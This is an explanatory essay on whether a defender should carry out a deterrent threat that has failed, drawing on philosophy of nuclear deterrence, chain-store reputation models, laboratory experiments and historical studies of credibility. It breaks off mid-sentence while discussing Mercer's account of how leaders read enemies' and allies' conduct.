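# Reputation and retribution as reasons to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed

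## What is there left to decide once a deterrent threat has failed?

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. Courts use it against burglars and firms use it against rivals who cut prices, but much of the theory took shape during the Cold War, when the act to be prevented was a nuclear attack. A *deterrent threat* is a declared intention to harm someone if they do a stated thing, made to stop them doing it. If the threat works, nobody has to inflict the harm. If the target does the thing anyway, the threat is a *failed threat*, and whoever made it must decide whether to inflict the harm. Inflicting it is the threat's *execution*.

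The decision whether to carry out the threat is strange because the reason for making it has gone. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observes in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a retaliatory strike cannot make a deterrent effective in retrospect. Gregory Kavka likewise points out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that the defender formed the intention to retaliate in order to prevent an offence, and that this benefit is now out of reach. Any justification for carrying out the threat has to come from somewhere else. The two usual justifications are reputation, meaning the effect on future opponents, and retribution, meaning what the attacker deserves.

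Defenders of deterrence have often preferred not to discuss what to do if it fails. Kenny thought "What do you do if the deterrent fails?" was the crucial question in the ethical debate, and complained that Cardinal Basil Hume, then the leading Catholic churchman in England, had declined to answer it. Writing in *The Times* in 1983, Hume accepted deterrence as a temporary expedient and condemned any use of nuclear weapons for indiscriminate slaughter, but about failure he said only that those concerned would bear a heavy responsibility. Kenny estimated that an American president would have about thirty minutes, the flight time of an intercontinental missile, to verify where an attack came from, judge the damage and choose a response.

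### One case and its terms

Suppose a state, the defender, has told a hostile neighbour that it will respond to any attack on its territory by destroying the neighbour's cities. Strategists call a nuclear attack on cities and population, rather than military forces, a *countervalue strike*. The neighbour has attacked anyway. The defender has lost a port, an air base and many thousands of people, but its government survives and its missiles still work.

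This fits Kavka's (1978) description of the typical deterrent situation in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. Someone is about to harm another party unjustly, and a defender intends, and threatens, to retaliate if he does. Kavka immediately added that retaliating could well be wrong. The wrongdoer might be insane, the retaliation might be out of proportion to the offence, or it might seriously harm people other than the wrongdoer. The last objection clearly applies to a strike on cities.

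A threat's *credibility* is how likely others think the defender is to carry it out. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, a review of research in international relations, use the word more broadly, for the extent to which others believe any of an actor's statements or implicit commitments. *Resolve* is how much cost or risk of war the defender will accept to get its way on an issue. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, treat it as private information, so outsiders have to guess at it. It depends on how much a state values what is at stake and how much it minds the cost of fighting, so it can differ from one issue to the next. A state's *reputation for resolve* is what outsiders come to believe about its resolve from its past conduct.

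Others may disbelieve a sincere threat or believe a bluff, so a threat's credibility can differ from the defender's resolve to carry it out. A credible threat can also fail. The attacker may have thought the defender was bluffing, but it may instead have fully believed the threat and decided that the prize was worth the punishment, or it may not have been weighing consequences at all. What carrying out the threat could still accomplish depends on what others believed. If they thought it was a bluff, carrying it out would show them they were wrong. If they already expected the defender to carry it out, doing so would teach them little, though holding back might teach them a good deal.

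### What retaliation would have to achieve

Suppose the attack causes the defender a loss of 100, by its own measure, and destroying the attacker's cities would add another 10. That 10 includes the risk of a further strike as well as the much smaller price of missiles. Kavka notes that deterrence theorists have worried most about the limited first strike, where retaliating is irrational because it invites a further strike on a country that still has much to lose. A one-in-ten chance of a further loss of 100 is by itself an expected loss of 10.

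If the choice affects nothing else, the defender loses 110 in total if it retaliates and 100 if it does not. The 100 is lost either way, so retaliating only adds a loss of 10.

The same problem arises outside nuclear deterrence. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop helping, since his neighbour will have to maintain the lane anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall to pieces. If the threat fails, carrying it out would ruin the neighbour's own way to the road, which he would rather maintain alone than lose. Gauthier discusses only threats like this one, where execution leaves both parties worse off. Only these threats raise the problem, because a defender that would gain by striking anyway has no difficulty in deciding.

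Now let there be a future. Another attack, whether by the same state or a different one, would again cost 100, and the chance of it is 30 per cent if the defender does nothing. Suppose retaliation would bring that down to 25 per cent. The expected further loss falls from 30 to 25, so the defender has paid 10 to save 5. If retaliation would bring the chance down to 15 per cent, it saves 15 for the same 10 and comes out ahead. The dividing line is at 20 per cent, a fall of exactly 10 percentage points. In general, retaliation pays only if

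(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a later attack if the defender holds back, *q* is the chance if it retaliates, *L* is the loss that the later attack would bring and *C* is what retaliation costs the defender. Dividing through by *L* gives the break-even condition: the drop in the chance of a later attack must exceed *C*/*L*, which here is 10/100.

Several things follow from this that are easy to miss:

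- The original loss is nowhere in the formula. A defender that has lost a lighthouse and one that has lost a province face the same sum, unless the size of the loss changes what other states conclude from the response.
- The drop cannot be bigger than the danger. If the chance of a later attack was only 8 per cent to begin with, retaliation that abolished it altogether would save 8 and cost 10.
- If retaliating costs as much as the later attack would, no drop is large enough. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes an influential school of nuclear strategy in the 1950s that conceded something close to this: with arsenals so large, a full-scale exchange would be suicidal and hence irrational.
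- *q* may turn out higher than *p*. Retaliation can frighten future attackers, but it can also give them a grievance.

The condition is also hard to apply in practice, because it compares a future in which the defender retaliates with one in which it does not. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can observe *p* − *q* directly.

The condition also counts harm to the people in the cities only so far as the defender cares about them, because *C* is the cost to the defender. Suppose the strike would do them 500 units of harm. If the defender gives that harm a tenth of the weight it gives its own losses, *C* rises from 10 to 60, and retaliation must cut the chance of a later attack by more than 60 percentage points. If the defender gives it full weight, *C* is 510, and no reduction in that chance could justify the strike on these grounds. Kavka argues that if being rational is just choosing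 effective means to one's ends, an agent utterly indifferent to a group of people might rationally strike all of them to get at one offender, and that this would still be wrong. A defender that passes the break-even test serves its own interests by retaliating, but it may still be wrong to retaliate.

### Looking ahead and looking back

A state under attack can have three quite different reasons for striking the attacker.

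The defender may want to stop the attack. If the enemy still has missiles to fire or troops advancing, a strike might destroy them or persuade the enemy's government to call a halt. This is ordinary defence, which raises plenty of moral problems, but a state that had never threatened anyone would have the same reason to act, so it can't be what makes a failed threat special. We can set it aside by assuming that the attack on the defender is over and that burning the enemy's cities would recover nothing.

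The defender may instead be thinking of what the attacker might try next time and of the lessons that *observers*, parties outside the dispute, might draw from it. This reason for retaliating is forward-looking because it depends entirely on what retaliation would cause. Kavka draws a comparison with criminal punishment, which is repeated, so the power to deter the next offender depends heavily on having been willing to punish the last one. The break-even condition measures reasons of this kind.

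The defender may also believe that the attacker deserves retaliation. *Retribution* is punishment justified by what the wrongdoer deserves, whatever its later effects, so it gives a backward-looking reason to retaliate. Kavka grants that retaliation would punish leaders who had committed an unprecedented crime, even where he thinks its other effects would make it plainly wrong.

A government that retaliates will probably appeal to all of these motives together, but they can be distinguished by changing the facts. If the attacker is permanently disarmed, the defender will never face another enemy, and nobody else is watching, the reputational reason disappears, but the attacker deserves exactly what he did before. If instead the attack resulted from a fault in a warning system, which the defender knows about and other states do not, nobody deserves punishment for aggression. Yet those states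 may draw the same lesson from retaliation as they would have if the attack had been deliberate. The original loss of 100, which was irrelevant to the break-even calculation, matters for desert, since how much someone deserves to suffer presumably depends in part on how much harm he did.

*Revenge* is harm done in return for an injury to satisfy the injured party, whether or not the target deserves it. The arithmetic can include that satisfaction. If the defender's citizens want to see the attacker suffer, and seeing it is worth more than 10 to them, the defender gains by retaliating even if there will never be another attack. Kavka accepts that a defender with this desire can be perfectly rational in retaliating. But a strong wish to hurt someone is no evidence that he deserves it, so an argument from retribution needs more than the wish to support it.

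### When the defender has staked its reputation

Philosophers have mostly approached failed threats through the paradox of deterrence. It can be right to sincerely intend to retaliate, because that is the best way to prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may only cause more harm, to no purpose, and it then seems wrong to carry out the intention even though it was right to form it.

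Kenny concluded that the intention is wrong as well, while Gauthier for a time held that fulfilling a rational intention is itself rational. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka and accepted both halves of the paradox, but said that it covers few cases. It excludes those in which retaliation would serve a genuine end or might serve one, and those in which the defender can foresee that it would look useful at the time. Lewis added that a defender can arrange such a case in advance, "as when one stakes one's reputation" to make a threat more credible. If that makes it right to retaliate, the paradox does not arise.

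The earlier example of the defender shows how this arrangement would work. Suppose the defender made its threat quietly and few states noticed. The chance of a later attack is 30 per cent if it holds back and 26 per cent if it retaliates. A difference of four points is too small to justify retaliation, so the defender should hold back, and its total expected loss is 130. Now suppose its president had sworn before the whole world to answer any attack. Holding back would then be a public climbdown, and the chance of a later attack would be 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the defender retaliated. That 15-point difference is enough to justify retaliation, as Lewis says it might be.

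But the oath also raised the defender's expected losses. It now expects to lose 140 if it holds back and 135 if it retaliates, both worse than the 130 it faced before swearing. In this example the oath created a reason to retaliate chiefly by making restraint worse. Swearing it may have been a sensible gamble, since it could have made the first attack less likely. Once the attack has come, the defender's reputational reason for burning cities is real, but a government that says "our credibility is at stake" is describing a problem it partly created. A government deciding what to threaten ought to consider in advance how much the threat would add to its losses if deterrence failed.

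Lewis's remark also does not establish that staking a reputation makes retaliation right in any actual case, because it leaves open which cases belong to the class it describes. Kavka's paradoxes concern a kind of case outside that class, which he calls a special deterrent situation. In it, a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things: that it probably must intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence; that this intention would very likely prevent the offence; that both harms are very large, with the threatened harm roughly as great as that of the offence or smaller; and that there would be conclusive moral reasons against carrying out the threat if the offence happened anyway. Kavka later explained that the long-range deterrent effects that can make retaliation rational elsewhere are, by definition, either absent or outweighed in such a situation.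 He warned readers against carrying over intuitions from criminal punishment, where there are always future offenders to consider.

Two people can therefore agree on all the philosophy and still disagree about whether to carry out a particular threat, because they disagree about how observers will react. The defender in the example still has a government and other rivals, and those rivals will certainly find out what it did. Whether carrying out the threat would make them more than 10 percentage points less likely to attack it later depends on how states, and the people who run them, form their expectations.

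## When does punishing one challenger pay by deterring the next?

Economists studying price wars have a precise account of how observers might learn from the way a defender treats a challenger. In their example, a chain store has a branch in each of many towns, and in each town a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or cut prices until both lose money. Sharing is better for the chain in that town, but it might start a price war anyway, hoping that firms in other towns will hear about it and stay away. Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, argued that this would not work if everyone is rational, everyone knows the payoffs, and the number of towns is fixed and known to all.

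### Selten's paradox

The chain is the defender. The local firms are challengers, who arrive one at a time and know what happened in every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs for each round, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | *a* |
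| Challenger enters, defender yields | *b* | 0 |
| Challenger enters, defender fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Suppose there is only one round. A challenger who expects a fight stays out, since *b* − 1 is less than 0, so the defender never has to carry out the threat. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. But the challenger has no good reason to expect a fight. Once the challenger has entered, the defender gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, so the defender will yield, and a challenger who sees this will enter.

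Now suppose there are ten challengers. When the tenth arrives, the defender has no later challenger to deter, so it will yield, and the tenth challenger, knowing this, will enter. Fighting the ninth challenger would be worthwhile only if it kept the tenth away, which it can't. The defender will therefore yield to the ninth as well, and the ninth, who can work this out, will enter. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the defender never fights.

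Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the defender has, for whatever reason, fought all nine earlier challengers, the tenth should still enter with complete confidence. It already knows what the defender gains and loses by fighting, so it can learn nothing from past conduct. Selten himself found this result hard to believe, and thought that a chain store would fight its early rivals and start sharing the market only near the end.

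If challengers keep coming for ever, there is no last round for the backward reasoning to start from, and Milgrom and Roberts show that a patient enough defender can then credibly threaten to fight every one of them. But an endless game also has infinitely many other equilibria, so there isn't much reason to expect the defender to build a reputation for fighting. In one, the defender never fights and every challenger enters. In some others, the defender fights everywhere except in towns whose number is a multiple of some large integer.

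### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, published their solution in the same journal issue. Both pairs kept the last round but dropped the assumption that challengers are certain about the defender.

In Kreps and Wilson's version, the defender is either *weak*, with the payoffs in the table, or *strong*, getting 0 from fighting and −1 from yielding. A strong defender might have lower costs than it appears to, or might enjoy being tough. Only the defender knows its type. Milgrom and Roberts assume instead that a calculating defender always loses something by fighting, but that challengers see a small chance that this defender fights by fixed rule. They suggest that the firm might be playing some larger game, might have bound itself in advance, or might leave its decisions to a committee with no consistent aims.

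A strong defender always fights. A weak one may fight too, since challengers might mistake it for a strong one. Let *s* be the probability that challengers assign to the defender being strong, and *n* the number of rounds left, including the present one. A challenger who enters can expect a payoff of *b* minus the probability of a fight, so it enters if that probability is less than *b*.

In the last round a weak defender yields, because there are no later challengers to deter. The chance of a fight is therefore *s*, and the last challenger enters if *s* is below *b*.

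With two rounds left, a weak defender has a reason to bluff. Suppose *s* is below *b*, so that the last challenger will enter unless its belief changes. If a weak defender always fought, the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the defender would have fought at a loss. If a weak defender never fought, a fight would prove that the defender was strong, and the last challenger would stay out. A weak defender would then gain *a* by giving up 1, so it would want to fight after all. The only consistent behaviour is therefore to fight some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises the challengers' belief to exactly *b*, where the last challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out.

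Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, determines how often that is. After a fight, the probability that the defender is strong equals *s* divided by the overall chance of a fight. For that probability to equal *b*, the overall chance of a fight must be *s*/*b*. The challenger with two rounds left therefore enters if *s*/*b* is less than *b*, which means *s* is less than *b*².

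The same step works for any number of rounds. With *n* left, a fight has to raise the belief to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the threshold for the next challenger, which gives

chance of a fight = *s* / *b*ⁿ⁻¹ (or 1, if that is smaller)

and the challenger enters if *s* is below *b*ⁿ. Because *b* is less than 1, this threshold shrinks with every extra round.

### The last rounds, step by step

Let *b* be 0.5, and suppose challengers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender is strong. The thresholds are 0.5 with one round left, 0.25 with two, 0.125 with three and 0.0625 with four. Since 0.1 lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, challengers stay out while four or more rounds remain, and one enters when three are left.

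| Rounds left | Belief that the defender is strong | Chance that a weak defender fights | Overall chance of a fight | Challenger's expected gain from entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 7/9 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With three rounds left, a fight has to raise the belief that the defender is strong from 0.1 to 0.25, so the overall probability of a fight is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. Strong defenders account for 0.1 of this and weak ones for the other 0.3. Since the defender is weak with probability 0.9, a weak defender fights with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third. The challenger's expected gain from entering is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it enters.

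The defender then yields six times out of ten. Everyone now knows that it is weak, and the last two challengers enter unopposed. It fights the other four times, and the next challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out. If that challenger stays out, nobody learns anything more, and the last one enters because the believed probability that the defender is not weak is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5. If it enters, a weak defender again fights one time in three, and a second fight raises that probability to 0.5.

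A weak defender leaves this decision to chance because it is indifferent between fighting and not fighting. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1, and keeping a challenger out raises it by *a*, so fighting breaks even if it raises the probability that the next challenger stays out by 1/*a*. (This is the earlier break-even condition, with *C* equal to 1 and *L* equal to *a*.) In equilibrium, an indifferent challenger stays out with exactly that probability.

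A weak defender has less reason to fight as the end approaches. If the belief stays at 0.1 throughout, it is certain to fight an entrant with five rounds left, but the probability falls to 7/9 with four left, 1/3 with three, 1/9 with two, and 0 in the last round. The defender loses 1 by fighting in any round, but fewer later challengers remain to be influenced, and the challengers know this. Over the last three rounds together, a weak defender expects a total payoff of 0, the same as if everyone knew it was weak.

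A weak defender profits from being mistaken for a strong one only in the earlier rounds. If *a* is 2 and there are twenty rounds, it expects to make 34, because seventeen challengers stay out. Kreps and Wilson note that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender is strong keeps challengers out whenever more than ten rounds remain.

### When a challenger enters anyway

No challenger enters in the early rounds of this equilibrium, so the defender never has to carry out its threat in those rounds. To analyze a failed threat, we need to know what the defender would do if a challenger did enter.

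Suppose a challenger enters with twenty rounds left, and *a* is still 2. If the defender fights, it loses 1, but the next sixteen challengers stay out and it collects 32. If it yields, it gets nothing now or later. A weak defender will therefore fight, even though fighting cannot undo the challenge. Selten's defender would have yielded, because fighting could not have changed anyone's mind.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an entry that early could only be a mistake. In Milgrom and Roberts's model it can also be rational, because challengers differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and some have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain of a fight. They correspond to the attacker who believed the threat and thought the prize worth the punishment. The defender fights them too. Fighting can be profitable even if it doesn't drive them out of the market, because it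 deters challengers who have better alternatives.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many such fights a determined defender would need. Suppose every challenger could get at least three quarters as much from staying out as from entering unopposed. If challengers initially think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the defender always fights, a defender who does will face at most four entries, however many markets it has. The limit is nine if they think the chance is one in a million, and fourteen if they think it is one in a billion.

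Whether firms behave like this is harder to establish. Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but concede that it's difficult to tell whether the lines were thinking of future entrants.

### Four conditions for a fight to pay

The weak defender's reason for fighting depends on four things, and it disappears if any one of them is missing.

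Punishing one challenger to deter the next is worthwhile only if there will be later challenges and the defender cares enough about them. Kreps and Wilson consider a defender that discounts the future, counting each round's payoff as only a fraction of the previous round's. If that fraction is below 1/(*a* + 1), or one third when *a* is 2, a weak defender yields to the first challenger. A chance that the challenges will stop has the same effect as discounting, so a weak defender who thought another round less than one-third likely each time would also yield. The later challenges can come from the same party. Kreps and Wilson get the same equilibrium if a single opponent plays every round, provided the defender has no doubts about that opponent's payoffs. If both sides have reputations to build, the contest becomes a war of attrition.

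Later challengers must also find out what the defender did. A fight they never hear about leaves *s* unchanged and has no effect on what the next challenger does. A defender can also yield in secret without damaging its reputation, so if neither retaliation nor retreat would be seen, it should retreat.

There must also be some doubt about which type the defender is. If *s* is zero, Selten's result holds. In the 1982 models, a single retreat reduces *s* to zero, because only a weak defender would ever yield, and no later fight can raise it again. This fragility is a large part of why reputation is worth protecting, and Kreps and Wilson admit that they biased their model by making reputation so easy to destroy.

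Fighting one challenger can deter the next even if the first knows that the defender loses by fighting. Milgrom and Roberts give an example of this with two challengers. Fighting the first lowers the defender's payoff by 0.2, and keeping the second out raises it by 1. The defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the second challenger also knows that fighting is a loss and will enter regardless, and a 50% chance that it doesn't know and will stay out if it sees a fight. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, and yielding is worth 0. The defender would fight, so the first challenger stays out. Likewise, a government whose attacker knows that retaliation is pointless may still have a reason to retaliate if other states are less well informed.

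Observers can also learn about a defender in other ways. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2025) add public news about the defender's type at the end of every round, whatever the defender does. For a state, this might be leaked cabinet minutes. The news gradually exposes a weak defender, which makes building a reputation less attractive, although a longer series of challengers makes it more attractive. Dilmé and Kolb find that reputation can still deter challengers if the news is not too informative and the defender loses little enough by fighting. Otherwise, a defender with a poor enough initial reputation will face entry in the first round, however long the game.

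Finally, the cases must be alike. In the models, the defender is the same type in every round, so a fight in one town is evidence of how it will act in the next. Milgrom and Roberts therefore limit their advice for antitrust authorities to markets that entrants could reasonably regard as similar. This condition is hard for states to meet because resolve can differ from one issue to another. For example, a country that fights for its capital reveals little about whether it would fight for an uninhabited island.

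Even when all this holds, punishing one challenger deters the next only if observers read a fight as a sign of strength, and the mathematics alone does not guarantee that they will. Kreps and Wilson describe a two-round equilibrium in which the challengers initially believe there is a two-thirds chance that the defender is strong. Strong and weak defenders alike yield to the first challenger. The second challenger stays out after seeing the defender yield, but would enter after seeing a fight because it would take fighting as evidence of weakness. Kreps and Wilson rule this equilibrium out as not very sensible, and they are surely right about price wars. In politics, though, it is not absurd to think that only an insecure government needs to make a show of force.

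They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome from such a game by choosing the right small doubt. Game theory doesn't determine what the challengers initially suspect, so the 1982 models establish only that it can be rational to fight one challenger to deter the next. How often it is rational is an empirical question, because it depends on what real observers believe.

### Laboratory tests

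An experimenter can impose the conditions and test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, did this with an eight-round lending game in which borrowers could build a reputation for honesty. In each round, one participant chose whether to lend, and the borrower then chose whether to repay. Borrowers usually did better by keeping the money, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower's payoffs made repaying the better choice. In theory, a borrower who would rather keep the money should repay at first and default more and more often towards the end.

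After many repetitions, people played roughly as predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying for longer. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders believed a further 17 per cent of borrowers preferred to repay, beyond the odds the experimenters had set. They called this belief a "homemade" prior.

The explanation did not hold up well when Ochs and Neral (1992) tested it in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. With the same payoffs, they got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicted. Their data also implied a homemade prior whose size was inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's. The theory therefore probably does not describe what people are doing, even though it fits one set of payoffs.

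In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game with one defender facing a different challenger in each of eight rounds. Weak defenders often fought every challenger in the early rounds, even in sessions where the experimenters had not created any strong defenders for them to imitate. The data contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions.

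In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran a later version of this experiment with international relations in mind. Students at Princeton played with either four or eight challengers. One defender in three was strong, and every challenger knew these odds and could see how the defender had responded to earlier entries. A weak defender got 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for yielding and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore gave a weak defender 90 points less than yielding, while keeping a challenger out gave 140 more. The ratio of 90 to 140 is 0.64, so an indifferent challenger should stay out 64 per cent of the time.

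When a defender faced four challengers, about 36 per cent of the challengers in each round should have entered, as long as the defender had never yielded. When a defender faced eight, the first three should have stayed out, because a weak defender with so many challengers still to come would certainly fight.

But more than 80 per cent of the first challengers in the short game entered, the rate in the long game was similar, and most weak defenders yielded to them. Weak defenders were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first challenger in the long game than in the short one, although the theory predicts the reverse. They fought too much in later rounds, and many continued until the second-to-last. Tingley and Walter report that Jung and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, in which half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet yielded still fought with one more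 challenger to come.

Nevertheless, from the third round on, a defender who had never yielded deterred most challengers, while one who had yielded faced many more entries. Weak defenders who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more in later ones.

The participants probably didn't just enjoy fighting, because weak defenders fought only 8 per cent of the time when Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single round. A sceptic could reply that 8 per cent is about as much doubt as Kreps and Wilson need. One participant advised weak defenders to fight in the first three rounds of the short game and yield in the fourth, when "no one's going to see the results of your action". Another considered only the current round and advised, "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Practice helped somewhat, but after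 four repetitions weak defenders in the long game still yielded to the first challenger about half the time.

The challengers may have adapted to this. If many weak defenders will yield at once, challenging in the first round is a good bet, and a defender who fights in that round stands out from those who don't plan ahead. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) gives a similar account in its reanalysis of 28 sessions of eight-round lending and chain-store games. In its model, short-term players learn from what they have seen, and long-term players may realise this and "teach" them by building up a record. The model fitted the data modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes, and most participants turned out to be sophisticated, increasingly so with experience.

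Experiments with more realistic markets have had mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) review several, including one that found no predatory pricing even under very favourable circumstances. Another found it, but later researchers could reproduce the finding only after simplifying the design. Bruttel and Glöckner describe Jung and colleagues' game as very stylised.

On balance, the experiments support the general idea of the 1982 models more than they support the models' calculations. People do treat a past fight as a reason to expect another, and some defenders exploit this. But the models predicted that doubling the number of challengers would make weak defenders much more willing to fight at the start, and it didn't. The models are therefore a poor guide to how willing a particular defender will be to fight for its reputation. Participants could also learn from past fights unusually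 easily, because they could see the defender's record and knew that its payoffs would be the same in every round.

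## Why do some scholars say leaders ignore an opponent's past follow-through?

Students playing the chain-store game treat a past fight as a sign that another will follow, and governments usually assume that their rivals think the same way. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by saying that defeat there "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". The threat failed the following year, when Syrian civilians were attacked with sarin. Obama then proposed air strikes on the Syrian government and said that America's credibility was on the line. The argument for carrying out his threat was largely about what other governments would conclude if he didn't.

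The economist Thomas Schelling gave this belief its best-known form during the Cold War, in books such as *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a country's commitments are interdependent, so if the United States left one Soviet probe unanswered, it would face bolder ones elsewhere. In the strongest version of the claim, giving way to one state over territory in Asia encourages a different state to mount a challenge in Europe. A defender who believed this would have to treat nearly every rival as a later challenger. The claim goes well beyond the chain-store models, in which a fight is informative only because the next case resembles the last.

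Several political scientists who have studied the historical record since the 1990s say that leaders hardly ever judge an opponent by whether it carried out its past threats.

### Press's two questions

Daryl Press has done the most extensive archival research. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), compares the belief that past conduct determines credibility with a rival theory that he later called *current calculus*. Under the rival theory, leaders believe a threat if they judge that the enemy has the power to carry it out successfully and interests important enough to justify the losses, even if that enemy has bluffed before.

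The two theories often make the same prediction, because a powerful state with a lot at stake will usually have a record of standing firm. Press therefore looked for episodes in which a state had backed down several times and then made another threat. His resulting book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005), covers German views of Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, American and British views of the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, and American views of the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014), a law-review essay on presidents' use of credibility arguments, points out that this choice of cases favours the theory Press rejects. The same governments faced each other repeatedly, within a few years, over similar issues, so leaders should have used an opponent's record in these cases if they ever do.

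Press tested both theories against how credibility changed over time and what reasons leaders gave in private. If past conduct matters, each retreat should make the next threat less believable, and leaders should talk about the enemy's broken promises. If current calculus theory is right, credibility should follow the military balance and the stakes, and leaders should talk about the enemy's forces and aims. Private records are better evidence of leaders' reasoning than speeches, because a leader who wants public support for a war has a strong incentive to invoke Munich.

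### Germany in the 1930s

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, argues that German leaders did not judge British and French threats by past follow-through. Had they done so, they should have given those threats little weight by 1939, because Britain and France had repeatedly given way as Germany expanded. Instead, they believed the threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. According to *Credibility and War Powers*, Press found that German leaders almost never referred to what the Allies had done before. He still thinks appeasement was a bad policy, but because it let Germany grow stronger, not because it damaged Allied credibility.

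The obvious evidence against Press is a 1939 speech in which Hitler told his generals why he felt safe invading Poland. He called his enemies worms and said he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed the year before to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. He was predicting their response from their past conduct, which Press says leaders do not do. One line in a speech meant to steady nervous generals is weak evidence against a pattern in the documents, but it still counts against Press because Hitler made the decision to invade.

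In a short review of *The Credibility of Power*, Suh raises a different objection, about the Austrian and Sudeten crises of 1938. Key German decision-makers thought, correctly, that the balance of power was heavily against Germany, but Hitler disagreed because he believed that Britain and France were unprepared for war. Press counts Hitler's view as support for current calculus because it was a view about power. Suh objects that this quietly changes the theory from one about the real balance of power to one about the perceived balance. A theory of what leaders believe probably should be about perceptions, but the change makes it harder to refute, because Hitler's low opinion of Allied readiness might itself have come partly from watching the Allies give way.

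### Four years of Soviet bluffs

The Berlin crises are the clearest example of Press's method. West Berlin was a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave and threatened to cut off their access to the city. He let the deadline pass without acting, then repeated the threat over the next three years and never carried it out.

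Press found in the American and British archives that Soviet credibility rose between 1958 and 1962, and that officials almost never mentioned Khrushchev's earlier bluffs. If past conduct determined credibility, American and British officials should have taken each new deadline less seriously than the one before. Current calculus predicts that they would take each one more seriously, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing throughout the period.

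In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had to guess how Khrushchev would respond to an attack on the island, and senior officials were convinced that he would move against Berlin at once. He had been threatening Berlin for four years without acting, but they didn't treat this as a reason for doubt. A New York Review of Books account of their debates describes their fear that he would respond where the balance of forces favoured the Soviet Union, notably in Berlin. He had the troops to take the city and had wanted the West out of it for years, so the answer to both of Press's questions was yes.

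The case is less decisive because Soviet power was growing while the bluffs accumulated. Soviet credibility would have risen if the bluffs did no damage, but also if they did some damage and the new missiles more than made up for it. Press needs the private discussions to rule out the second possibility, but leaders' failure to mention past behaviour there is ambiguous too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, accept that leaders in these crises talked more about capabilities and resolve than about past behaviour, but object that past behaviour may already have shaped those leaders' estimates of what the other side wanted.

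It was also unclear whether Khrushchev had backed down in 1958 and 1959. George and Smoke (1974), in their study of American deterrence, note that the Soviet ultimatum could be read as a deadline for starting negotiations. Khrushchev suggested this reading privately two days later, his deputy Anastas Mikoyan did so publicly in January, and the challenge gradually gave way to diplomatic messages. An official who thought Khrushchev had merely postponed the confrontation would not have seen a broken threat. A defender that had sworn to destroy an attacker's cities would find it much harder to make its threat seem ambiguous just after its own cities had been hit.

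### Mercer on why enemies rarely look weak

Press describes what leaders do but says little about why. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), offers a psychological explanation. People can attribute someone's actions to his character or to his circumstances, and he gains a reputation only when they attribute them to his character. A government that thinks its rival backed down out of timidity will expect the rival to back down again, but a government that thinks the rival backed down because the rival's army was being reorganised has no reason to expect the same once that army is ready.

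Mercer argues that people choose between these explanations partly according to what they wanted to happen. They put unwelcome behaviour down to character and welcome behaviour down to circumstances. An enemy's retreat is welcome, so it seems forced, while an enemy's firmness is unwelcome and confirms that he is aggressive. For allies the pattern reverses:

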